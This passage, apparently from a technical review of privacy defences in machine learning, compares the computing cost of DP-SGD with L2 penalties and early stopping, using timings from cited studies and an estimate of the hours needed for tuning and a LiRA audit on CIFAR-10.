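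| Khalil and colleagues | Purchase100 | 1,201 s | 3,507 s | 2.9 times |
| | CIFAR-10 | 3,558 s | 7,738 s | 2.2 times |

(The DP-SGD times for the first two studies are for ε = 8.)

The first two studies date from 2022 and used TensorFlow Privacy, an early library, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report an overall slowdown of 15 to 40 times, which they attribute to losing the speed of batch processing when each record is clipped separately. The library can also clip small groups of records together, which is faster but makes the model less accurate, so Lomurno and Matteucci chose the slowest setting. The CIFAR-10 slowdown that Khalil and colleagues measured is close to the JAX-Privacy result for convolutional networks.

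Changing the clipping rule takes little extra time. The layer-wise method of Meng and colleagues took 4% to 10% longer per step than ordinary DP-SGD, but used 11% to 59% more memory.

Private training also loses less speed than ordinary training when spread over many GPUs. With 80 GPUs, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues reached 69% of the ideal speed-up with DP-SGD and 53% with ordinary training, which sends updates so often that the network connecting the machines becomes a bottleneck. At these rates, if DP-SGD took three times as long as ordinary training on one GPU, it would take about 2.3 times as long on 80.

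### Costs that timings per step leave out

Total computation depends on how many gradients the developer computes, which is the number of records times the number of passes through the data times the number of altered copies of each record. A larger batch doesn't increase this number if the number of passes stays the same, but the large batches that suit DP-SGD work best with more passes.

The settings that Aerni and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 show how much this can vary:

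| Training | Batch size | Passes | Copies | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 256 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| DP-SGD, 88% version | 2,048 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| DP-SGD, 91% version | 64 | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| DP-SGD, 92% version | 64 | 25 | 8 | 200 |

Aerni and colleagues say that their DP-SGD models needed about as much computation as the most efficient defences they studied. The gradient counts make this plausible for the 91% version. If each gradient takes two to three times as long as in ordinary training, the whole run takes 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. By comparison, SELENA trains 25 networks before its final one, and the self-supervised defences make 900 passes.

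By the same estimate, the 88% version, which protected canaries better, would take 16 to 24 times as long as ordinary training. It needed more than twelve times as many gradients as the 91% version.

### The total for one task

The CIFAR-10 times of Khalil and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a developer would spend on DP-SGD, compared with an L2 penalty and early stopping. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

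- The developer has one GPU and does one run at a time.
- An L2 penalty doesn't change the length of a run, since it added only 15 seconds to the 3,558-second baseline. Early stopping ends the run after 2,024 seconds, as it did without the penalty.
- The developer already has good settings for ordinary training and only needs to try five strengths of L2 penalty.
- For DP-SGD, the developer fixes the clipping norm, batch size and number of passes, and tries five learning rates with four noise multipliers, which makes 20 runs.
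- The developer then trains 64 new models with the chosen settings and audits them with LiRA.

| | DP-SGD | L2 penalty and early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 7,738 s | 2,024 s |
| Tuning runs | 20 | 5 |
| Tuning time | 43 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Time to train 64 models for the audit | 138 hours | 36 hours |
| Total | 181 hours | 39 hours |

Tuning takes about 15 times as long with DP-SGD, because each run takes 3.8 times as long and there are four times as many runs. If the L2 search also needed 20 runs, tuning would take only 3.8 times as long with DP-SGD. With the audit included, the total time is less than five times as long, because the audit requires 64 models for either defence and accounts for most of the time in both columns. Skipping the audit would save the most time, but the developer would have no evidence that either defence works.

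The two totals are about a week and about a day and a half, and neither is large for a small network. However, the DP-SGD network in this example was about 30 percentage points less accurate than the networks with moderate L2 penalties. If the developer used eight copies of each image to improve accuracy, each run would take about 17 hours. The 20 tuning runs would then take about two weeks, and the audit models another 46 days.

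Training only the last layer of a pre-trained network avoids most of this. With 5,000 trainable parameters, a per-record gradient takes 20 kB instead of 346 MB. The developer can also run each record through the frozen layers once, store the result, and reuse it in every tuning run and audit model.
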